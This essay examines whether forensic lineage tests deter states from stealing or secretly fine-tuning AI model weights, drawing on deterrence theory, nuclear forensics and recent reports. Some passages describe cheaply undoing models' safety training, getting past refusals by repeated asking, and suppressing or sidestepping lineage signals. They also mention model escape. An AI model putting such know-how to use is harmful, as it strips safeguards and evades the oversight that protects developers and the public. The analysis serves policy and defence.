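# Does lineage detection deter states from stealing or covertly fine-tuning AI model weights?

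## Stolen weights, derived models and what it means to deter a state

A lineage test is a statistical or forensic test of whether one AI model derives from another. Researchers developed these tests mainly to protect property, so that a company that has spent heavily on a model can prove that a competitor's product is a renamed, altered copy. But a government could also steal a foreign developer's model, or secretly retrain one it holds lawfully for a purpose it had agreed to avoid. In either case, a test could later link the altered model to its source, and a government that expects this may decide against stealing or retraining the model. Whether it does depends on the test's accuracy, but also on whether outsiders can get enough access to the altered model to test it and whether anyone will act on a positive result.

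### Why a copied file is enough

A large language model such as Claude or GPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. RAND, an American research institute that has studied how to protect weights from theft, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in an enormous number of small steps until the arithmetic turns a question into a good answer. The final values contain what the model has learned, so another computer with a copy of the weights, the same program and suitable chips can run the model with the same abilities.

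Developing a model's weights costs far more than copying them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the development cost of leading closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost but still needs chips, electricity and competent engineers to run the model, which a large state can usually find. The theft may also be hard to notice, because the owner still has the original copy and the only trace may be some odd entries in a network log.

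Holding a model's weights is also different from having access to the model. Customers normally send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks. An outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Cutting off the key was enough because nobody had taken the weights.

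A developer can't cut off access to a stolen model file by revoking a key. The thief could run the model without the developer's oversight and without some of its safeguards, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report.

### How one model becomes another

A state that steals a model will probably soon modify it to work in the state's language, operate the state's tools and stop refusing certain requests. Each modification produces a derivative, meaning a model made from another model.

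Fine-tuning, the most common method, is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or abilities. In *ATTNDIFF*, a paper on a new lineage test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gathered descendants of Meta's Llama-2-7B whose further training ranged from 5 million tokens (fragments of words) for a finance model to 700 billion for a mathematics model. Removing safeguards takes very little data or computing. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues managed something similar with roughly one hundred examples. These were open models, which anyone may download, but the method needs only the weights, so a thief with a closed model could try the same thing.

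Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the resulting model has several parents. Compression deletes some of a model's weights or stores them less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

Distillation trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher") without copying any weights. Someone with stolen weights can use it to move abilities into a student with a different internal design. Someone without the weights can also distill the teacher by sending it a great many questions. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused several Chinese companies of doing this. Proof that a model learned from Claude's outputs is therefore not proof that anyone stole Claude's weights.

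A lineage test measures some trait of the source model and the suspect, and checks whether the two are more alike than unrelated models would be. The test that Zhang and colleagues propose gives both models pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how each model's attention (its internal weighting of which words bear on which) shifts between the two sentences, and scores how similar the shifts are. This requires access to the internals of both models, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect has been released by its holder or seized. Other tests use the text a model generates, so the examiner needs only to question the suspect or collect enough of its output. Every test requires either the suspect model or its output, and some record of the source for comparison. If the source is a closed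 model, the examiner needs the developer's cooperation to get that record.

### Two acts, and what a test would prove about each

Stealing closed weights means taking a file that the developer never meant to share, for example through a network intrusion, a bribed engineer or a spy on the payroll. In a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already sought jobs there and that it expected more to do so (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join. Possessing stolen weights is itself wrongful, so if a lineage test shows that an army is running a fine-tuned copy of a model its developer never released, the test comes close to proving that the army or someone earlier in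 the supply chain stole the file.

Covert fine-tuning means secretly altering weights that a state already holds, in breach of a licence, an export condition or an agreement. The state may have downloaded public weights, such as those of BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project whose licence restricts how it may be used. Or a developer may have installed a model in a government's data centre on stated terms. Nobody disputes where such a model came from, so an inspector learns nothing new from a test showing that it descends from its source. The inspector needs to know what changed and whether the terms allowed it. Lineage evidence helps only in narrower cases, such as when a state presents the altered model as its own work or claims to have deleted the original.

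Covert fine-tuning can follow theft, since most thieves would fine-tune the weights they stole. Whether a government hopes to prevent the theft or the fine-tuning still matters for deterrence.

### One stolen file, from theft to response

Suppose an intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased American model and the developer doesn't notice. If the developer had caught the transfer in progress, the case would be an ordinary computer intrusion, and lineage testing would play little part in it.

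The service moves the stolen weights to its own data centre, fine-tunes away the refusals and gives the model to a unit that looks for flaws in foreign software. This is internal use, meaning that the model runs only inside a state's own agencies, laboratories or trusted firms. In its 2026 position on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Anthropic was describing a model the state trained itself, but a state could also keep a stolen model internal, and while it did, outsiders would have nothing to test.

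The next step is surfacing, when a derivative, or enough of its output, becomes available to someone who can test it. A state-owned company might build a product on the model, or the service might share it with an ally that guards it badly. A defector could bring out a copy, or foreign spies could steal it back. The state chooses only some of these events, and much of the argument over deterrence depends on how likely they are and how soon they happen.

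Suppose a developer tests a new product and the result suggests that its model derives from the developer's own. The test reveals little about who was responsible. The company selling the product may have stolen the weights, received them from an intelligence service, bought them from criminals or distilled its model from the original's answers. Attribution means working out who carried out a theft and saying so, privately or publicly. It draws on other evidence, such as network logs, intercepted messages and informants. A government then has to decide whether to respond with sanctions, indictments, trade restrictions or something else. It may prefer to do nothing because it wants a trade deal or because the accusation would expose an informant.

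Lineage testing leads to a penalty only if the stolen model surfaces, the test identifies it, the theft is attributed to a state, and a government is willing to act, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. If the model has a one in ten chance of ever surfacing, even a perfect test can't raise the chance of a penalty above one in ten, and each doubt about attribution or political will lowers it further. Improving the test from very good to flawless would barely change the result. A government might also learn of the theft from a spy inside the foreign service and punish it without ever seeing the model. That possibility deters too, but it would exist without lineage tests, so the tests add deterrence only through the thefts they expose that would otherwise stay hidden.

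### What it means to deter

The standard vocabulary of deterrence comes from the Cold War. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described deterrence as discouraging an enemy from acting by making it expect losses and risks that outweigh its potential gain. In his account, a would-be aggressor estimates how much it values the objective, how likely it is to achieve it, what the other side might do in response, including nothing, and how much each possible response would hurt.

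Snyder separated two ways of changing those estimates. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed or too burdensome to attempt. For model weights, that means guarding the file so well that stealing it looks hopeless or not worth years of effort. Deterrence by punishment leaves the chance of success unchanged and threatens harm afterwards. Lineage tests fall under a more recent category, deterrence by detection, which means discouraging an act by making exposure likely. Detection still depends on a form of punishment, because it deters a state only if the state expects exposure to harm it, even if the harm is only embarrassment or the loss of a supplier.

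The state makes all of these estimates itself, before it acts, so an accurate test can fail to deter it. Officials planning a theft may never have heard of the test. They may know it well but believe that their model will never leave their facilities, or trust their engineers to disguise it. They may expect nothing worse than public condemnation, or want the model badly enough to accept sanctions. A mediocre test could still deter officials who overrate it.

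A test can deter a state only if the state knows about it and believes it works, which is a reason to publish the method along with evidence for it. But Zhang and colleagues also consider an opponent who has learned their procedure, obtained some of the test sentences and retrained the stolen model to suppress the signal the test detects. The more a government reveals to make the test credible, the more it helps that opponent.

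### No confirmed theft, and how little that settles

As of the first week of December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues knew of none as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes, but he named no model or incident in that sentence, which Anthropic quotes.

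On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale of weight protection, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Protection at that level is good enough against criminal gangs but not against a capable state's hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had said that its safeguards do not aim to stop state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws. None of this shows that anyone has stolen the weights.

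The clean record is less reassuring because a theft could go undetected or unreported. A company that cannot keep a state's hackers out may well fail to notice that they copied a file, especially since the original is still in place. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments hold classified intelligence about such attackers that AI developers do not have. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its customer relationships and share price, and an intelligence agency may do so to protect its source. If a state uses the model only internally, outsiders have no derivative to test.

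The lack of publicly known cases is decent evidence against frequent, sloppy theft. If several states had been stealing frontier weights and using them carelessly, a recognisable copy would probably have turned up by now, just as other intrusions have come to light. But the lack of cases is very weak evidence against one or two careful operations, which are the kind a capable state would try to run. It also does not show that fear of being traced has deterred anyone, because the public record would look the same whether states never tried, tried and failed, or succeeded and kept the secret.

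## The case that traceable copies deter theft

Most ways of earning money or influence from a stolen model involve giving outsiders access to it. A state-owned company can sell access, a ministry can offer the model to friendly governments, or a laboratory can publish it and take the credit. If any of those outsiders can run a lineage test, the thief has to choose between using the model openly and keeping the theft secret, even if nobody noticed the theft when it happened. A government that anticipates this will expect to gain less from stealing, and may decide that the remaining benefit isn't worth the effort.

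### What recognition would cost a thief

Test designers often have in mind a thief who sells access to the stolen model. *LiteGuard* (2026), a paper on recognising copied neural networks, treats it as typical for a thief to disguise a stolen model and offer it as an online service. The owner sends the service inputs that draw distinctive responses from the original, and checks whether the suspect model responds in the same way. The thief can't easily keep the owner out of a service that anyone can use.

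Publishing a copied model's weights exposes more evidence of its origin. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the model files. The examiner measures how widely the numbers in each block of weights are spread and compares the pattern with the source model's. According to the paper, further training does not easily erase this pattern.

Even in a private sale to another government, a cautious buyer could demand an inspection first. *SELF* (2025) describes a procedure in which the owner flags a suspect model and a verifier gets temporary access to the weights of both the suspect model and the owner's. An ally or a purchasing ministry could require a similar check before any deal, if the developers of the likely source models agreed to take part.

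Customers who had no part in the theft would then have reasons to drop the model. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, mentions two relevant proposals in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). One would have victims of cyber espionage sue the foreign companies that profit from their trade secrets, and the other would bar imports of goods made with those secrets. Both would require proof that the product came from the stolen secret, and a lineage test could supply much of that proof for an AI model.

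How much a thief loses by being traceable depends on how much it would gain from using the weights openly. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty blog post, doubts that open uses are worth much, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but probably not if free models are only a few months behind. Banerjee also thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because the developer could easily recognise them and publishing them would seriously harm diplomatic relations. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that the thief can use secretly to speed up its own AI research.

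If that is right, tracing mostly removes benefits that a state hardly wanted. It is more likely to deter a government that hopes to build an AI export industry or win allies by giving them good models, since it can do neither in secret.

### Being watched

*Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) rests on the premise that governments are less likely to attack if they know that others are watching constantly and can publicise what they see. The paper addresses the risk that China or Russia might seize a neighbour's territory before the United States could react, which would be much more visible than stealing or covertly fine-tuning model weights. It proposes assigning 92 long-endurance drones to watch parts of the Western Pacific and Europe, at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year.

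The drones would deter attacks by giving early warning, so that allied forces could gather in time to defeat them. They would also collect evidence that embarrassed the attacker and helped to justify a response, as American spy-plane photographs did in 1962 after the Soviet Union denied putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Mahnken and colleagues think the chance of detection only has to be high enough to make an attacker's leaders doubt that they will succeed. They also think the drones should be easy to see, so that those leaders notice them.

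The point about doubt applies well to stolen models. A thief can check a disguised model against today's lineage tests but not against the tests researchers will invent in five years, which examiners can apply to any copy or output that has got out in the meantime. A government that launches a product built on stolen weights therefore risks detection for as long as those copies or outputs survive.

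A lineage test can't give early warning, as a drone does when it spots tanks before they cross a border, because it finds a stolen model only after the thief has it. The only deterrents left are embarrassment and whatever response follows. *Bad Idea*, a critical essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, considers these far too weak. It argues that Russia denied taking Crimea and meddling in foreign elections, and suffered limited consequences despite plenty of public evidence. The essay accepts that deterrence requires detection, but argues that detection achieves little unless a government has already shown that it will respond.

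### Entanglement and norms

Nye's work suggests a partial answer, because exposure can hurt a state even if no government sets out to punish it. Besides punishment and denial, he describes two other restraints, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that states depend on each other, so a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. In 2009, for example, China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would cost China a lot, and the government sided with the bank. Norms restrain a state because breaking them damages its reputation.

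Nye argues that norms need at least some attribution to deter an attack, while entanglement can work without it. A Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid would damage China's economy too, whether or not anyone proved who was responsible. Copying a file does no such damage, so a state that steals from a major trading partner loses nothing until the theft is discovered. Entanglement therefore probably deters weight theft only through the risk of exposure, which makes traceability more useful against theft than against sabotage. A state whose companies rely on foreign customers, chips and research partners has much more to lose from exposure than North Korea, Nye's example of a poorly connected state.

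The relevant norm also covers only theft for economic advantage. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support cyber theft of intellectual property for that purpose. Selling a stolen model would break that promise, but an intelligence agency that used one only for spying could say it had complied.

Lineage tests could help most by providing evidence that can be made public. After the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first avoided explaining in full how it knew that North Korea was responsible, and many technical experts were sceptical. Nye writes that the scepticism faded after a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, which revealed a sensitive source. A government could publish a lineage result without exposing an intelligence source, and a laboratory in a neutral country could repeat the test if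 the developer supplied something to compare. The result still wouldn't identify who took the file, but the company selling the model would be pressed to explain where it came from. Writing about cyber operations generally, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) argue in the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* that defence alone appears insufficient and that holding states accountable for what they do online would add to deterrence.

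### Does certainty matter more than severity?

Supporters of traceability can also draw on research about ordinary crime. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls the chance of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. If states behave the same way, a good chance of exposure might deter theft even with modest penalties.

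Some of the studies behind this finding compare people who face different sentences for similar crimes. When Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders with criminal records to federal courts, which gave much longer sentences, researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. Another study found almost no drop in offending among young people in Florida when they turned 18 and faced adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, though the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit.

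Nagin argues that getting caught must lead to something unpleasant if it is to deter. He cites a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of a short spell in jail persuaded many people to pay their overdue fines. The evidence that harsher penalties add little deterrence comes mostly from making long sentences longer. Governments that steal secrets often face light penalties or none, so their situation is closer to that of the people with unpaid fines, for whom a small but real penalty made a difference.

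The certainty of being caught may deter people partly because of informal penalties. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, a job and social standing before any court passes sentence. States face roughly similar penalties when allies grow wary and customers leave. Weight theft is also planned and done for gain. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review written for an American project on strategic deterrence, notes that deterrence works better on economically motivated crimes such as burglary than on crimes committed in the heat of the moment.

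Other parts of the research give less support to deterrence. Tyler writes that law enforcement relies heavily on the public overestimating the risk of punishment. A publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced offences until drivers realised they were still unlikely to be caught. An intelligence service is harder to fool, since estimating such risks is part of its job. Tyler also describes the effects of deterrence as weak overall, and cites a suggestion that a risk below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. Nobody has shown that this threshold applies to governments, but if a similar one did, a one in ten chance of exposure would do little or nothing to deter them.

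A government also differs from an individual offender because, as Nye observes, different parts of a state can see the same gains and losses very differently. The spy agency that obtains a model may care little about export contracts that the trade ministry stands to lose. Courts routinely punish the people police arrest, but no comparable system exists for punishing states. The criminological finding is a good reason to raise the chance of exposure before threatening harsher penalties, but it doesn't suggest that exposure alone would be enough to deter states.

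### The nuclear comparison

The closest existing parallel to deterring theft with lineage tests is nuclear forensics, which works out where nuclear material came from by measuring its isotopes and impurities and comparing them with records of known material. The United States included it in its counterterrorism strategy in 2006. According to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, the hope was that hostile states would not help nuclear terrorists if they could foresee laboratory analysis leading to American retaliation.

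Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, make the best-developed case that traceability deters such transfers. They argue that a leader would pass a bomb to terrorists only in the hope of staying anonymous, and that this hope is unrealistic. Investigators had identified the group behind 97% of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Once they knew the group, they would have little trouble finding the sponsor, because few countries sponsor terrorism and only one of those, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A state would also give a bomb only to a group it knew well, which narrows the search further.

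Lieber and Press put little weight on forensics. In a Belfer Center brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they say attribution comes from phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. They also urge American officials to stop downplaying their ability to trace an attack, since this encourages enemies to think they could get away with one.

Some analysts doubted that tracing would deter. An article from FPRI (2007), an American foreign policy institute, called the prospects uncertain and recommended that the United States keep its threats ambiguous. Baxter (2015), in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics?*, objected that laboratories would be too slow. Useful results would take 21 to 90 days on optimistic assumptions, whereas governments hit by major terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004 had retaliated after 22 days on average, and half of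 them within 12. The attackers were known in 37% of chemical, biological or radiological attacks, compared with 85% of conventional ones.

Baxter's timing problem is much less serious for AI models. Copying a file doesn't leave a grieving public demanding a military response. Examiners can spend months on a suspect model and repeat the test as often as they like, although the thief can use the model in the meantime.

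The comparison fails in more important ways. A nuclear explosion would prompt a massive investigation, while copying a file may go unnoticed. The likely punishment also differs. *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts that Lieber and Press ask whether Israel would really spare Iran after a nuclear attack by Hezbollah just because some doubt remained about who supplied the bomb. A leader may hold back for fear of annihilation even if the chance of discovery is small, but sanctions or a lost trade deal give much less reason to, and the accusing government will want firmer proof before it acts.

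Lineage tests also lack the short list of suspects that nuclear forensics has. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and tracing a bomb's material points to the state that supplied it as the suspect. Few companies develop frontier models, so an examiner similarly has only a few possible sources to check, but a match identifies the developer whose model was stolen, and investigators still have to find the thief.

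### A proposed national strategy

In July 2026 a group of AI security specialists gave a national AI deterrence strategy the highest average score for importance among possible priorities for their field. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed senior figures to draw up a list of priorities, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the list. Seven more experts judged how hard each item would be to carry out. The deterrence strategy did not reach the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which took difficulty and existing efforts into account.

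The deterrence section argues that adversaries may see little risk in stealing American models because the United States hasn't said how it would respond. It recommends a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials, along with a short public statement that leaves some responses vague. Possible responses to the theft of weights include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Outside researchers could first work out which responses suit which acts, what existing law allows and how rival governments would interpret the threats. Senior officials would then have to coordinate the relevant departments, since no office currently has that job.

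These are policy proposals, and Gekker and colleagues say the framework needs no new technical capabilities. They think the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to offer proof that the public will believe. Lineage tests could help provide that proof once a stolen model surfaces. The strategy would in turn add a declared consequence for a state that is caught, which the tests alone lack. Gekker and colleagues aim only to make hostile acts rarer and less severe, and they warn that publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets could advertise their value and vulnerability.

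The ranking shows what a small group of specialists thinks is important, but it isn't evidence that a declared strategy would deter anyone. Some of its organisers also have a financial interest in AI security. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers check the work for bias. The disclosure gives examples of recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as security audits and tools for overseeing agents, and the deterrence strategy is not among them.

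## The case that a state can use stolen weights in secret

Nobody outside a government can run a lineage test on a model that never leaves the government's buildings. The case against deterrence also depends on the claim that the most valuable uses of stolen weights, such as breaking into foreign networks or speeding up a state's own AI research, need no customers, allies or publicity. If that is true, a state would lose very little by using the weights only in secret, and lineage tests would barely affect its decision whether to steal them.

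### Which motives expose the model

Banerjee lists seven reasons someone might steal frontier weights, though he thinks several are poor ones. Only two involve giving the public access to the model.

| Motive | Who could test the model? | Banerjee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access through a public service | Anyone | Unprofitable, because the developer has more chips and could release something better |
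| Learning how the developer trains its models | Nobody outside | Little to learn from the weights alone |
| Removing safeguards for misuse | Nobody outside | Useful for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism |
| Selling the weights to another state | The buyer | Perhaps $100 million or more, though he doubts it |
| Using a model before its release | Nobody outside | Decent value if it greatly speeds up AI research |
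| Escape by the model itself | Depends on where it goes | Not a state's motive |
| Publishing the weights out of ideology | Anyone | Unlikely for a state, because exposure would be diplomatically costly |

Banerjee suggests that a developer could recognise its model by training it to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, then entering the phrase into any suspicious service. This would work well on a public website but not on a military network, where the developer could not enter the phrase.

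Banerjee's short list leaves out much of an intelligence service's routine work, so assessing the argument for secret use requires looking more closely at the uses.

### Hacking with the safeguards off

Once a state has the weights, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says this training is often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Tests with the safeguards switched off therefore give a fair idea of what a thief would get.

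AISI published such a test on 1 December 2026. Its researchers had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. They followed many recommended defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started without login details, on a machine that could reach the network, and had to take administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

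The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A hacking unit could run many attempts at once for less than the salary of one skilled employee. The victims would see an intrusion and might recover some of the attacker's tools, but an examiner would get much less evidence from those than from a service that will answer any question.

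Some of the test's conditions made the models' task easier. Zorz notes that nobody was defending the network, that AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, Elite. A stolen model like this would let a state attack a much larger number of ordinary targets. It might not get the state into the best-protected ones, which a capable intelligence service already attacks with its own experts.

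### Intelligence, weapons and surveillance

Intelligence agencies have a particular reason to want a model they can run themselves. An agency that intercepts thousands of foreign emails can't use an American company's servers to translate and summarise them, because the company could read them. AISI lists private hosting, which sends no data back to the provider, as a benefit of openly published models. A stolen closed model would offer the same privacy and be more capable. Analysts would still have to check its work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of employees. But a model that makes mistakes is still useful for sorting large numbers of documents.

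For weapons research, the evidence is mostly speculation about future systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might help a state design new kinds of drone, track submarines that now evade detection, or find an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers. The paper is about AI more advanced than today's and gives no evidence that a current model could do these things. If one could, the resulting weapon might reveal little about the model used to develop it. An enemy could shoot down a drone that carries a compressed copy of a stolen model and examine the copy, but a drone that the model only helped to design would contain nothing for a lineage test to compare.

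Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Police could use a model to search messages and camera footage and pick out people to investigate. The people under surveillance would see the visits and arrests but not the model. This use is easy to hide from foreign examiners, but it is a weaker reason to steal weights because much of the work is repetitive and a free model may do it well enough.

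### Speeding up the state's own AI research

Banerjee's preferred target for theft is an unreleased model. As an example of its value, he imagines OpenAI internally using a future GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times faster. A state that stole the weights could give the model to its own researchers and get the same speedup, which might let a country that is behind overtake the leader. Without such a gain, he thinks an unreleased model may not be worth much more than a released one.

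One such model was OpenAI's Astra. In August 2026, before releasing it, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's researchers were already working with Astra, and the company responded by restricting it to more secure research environments. OpenAI's safety overview for the released GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. Until release, the company's most capable model may therefore exist only on its own servers, and outsiders who came across a stolen copy's output would have no familiar output to compare it with.

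Both leading American laboratories have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. Before June, the AI total was smaller than the human total. By October, OpenAI's agents completed without any help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its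 own models to rate the work, so the exact share should be treated with some caution, but both companies report a rise.

These figures don't yet amount to Banerjee's fivefold acceleration. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks it studied. Faster staff also don't speed up a whole laboratory by the same factor, because experiments still take time and computing power. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes this and guesses that making staff about five times faster would be enough. Even on that guess, a fivefold boost to researchers would double a state's progress, still a large gain from stealing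 one file.

Using the stolen model for research can also produce a model the state can release. Suppose the stolen model writes code, monitors training runs and suggests experiments while the state trains a new model from scratch. The new model is not a derivative, since it shares no weights with the stolen one and did not learn from its answers. The state can sell it abroad, and an accurate lineage test will find no link. Training on the stolen model's answers would make the new model a distilled copy, but a careful laboratory could keep those answers out of the training data.

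### What the thief has to supply

Running a model takes chips, and how many varies greatly with the use. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At that rate a laboratory of 500 researchers would use $1.2 million of AI a day, enough to pay for about 7,000 typical break-ins on Zero Energy. A thief would pay for hardware and electricity instead of list prices, so these figures show the difference in scale only roughly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's power will depend on how many chips it has as well as how capable its AI is.

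A shortage of chips therefore weakens the case for stealing a model to speed up research or monitor a whole population, but it barely limits hacking. A poor and isolated country such as North Korea, which has little to lose from exposure anyway, could still attack a great many networks with the chips it has. The shortage also does not push thieves towards uses that a lineage test could catch, because serving millions of paying customers takes a lot of chips too.

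Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, where engineering includes writing code and overseeing training. Stolen weights also contain little of the knowledge needed for either. Banerjee thinks they reveal the model's design but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask it for the company's secrets. A commenter on his post doubted that current models have learned such secrets. The thief may also have trouble running the model efficiently without the developer's software. OpenAI's agents succeeded at writing that kind of code unaided only 25% of the time.

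A state can use and fine-tune an excellent stolen model even if it can't build the next one. That inability lowers the value of the theft most for countries with no serious AI laboratories. China has such laboratories, so it would lose less. Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets as well. If so, a lack of know-how would deter theft even less, because the thief could use the stolen methods to train a new model from scratch, and a lineage test can't detect those methods.

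### A lead of a few months

A state that wants a capable model without safeguards can often download one. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model published in June 2026, roughly matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. The downloadable models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on one simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who got past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

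The comparison suggests that stealing weights gives a state a lead of several months over free models. That removes most of the reason to steal for surveillance or routine document work, where last year's abilities may be enough. States have more reason to steal for hacking, where being first to find a flaw can decide whether an attack works, and for research, where the purpose is to get ahead. The lead may also be longer than AISI's figures imply. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether free models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026. It also counted from each closed model's release, so a thief who takes a model before release also gains the months of internal use.

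Any lead a model has shrinks quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a much harder simulated attack, in all 12 runs. AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a seven-month-old model can manage tasks only a little over a third as long as the newest model can.

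A state that steals weights once therefore has a valuable model for perhaps half a year and an ordinary one after that. To stay at the frontier it would have to steal again, but Banerjee points out that a developer that noticed the first theft would tighten its security, so the state might get only one chance. Even without lineage tests, the state would have a reason to keep the model secret, because a public launch could alert the developer and prevent another theft.

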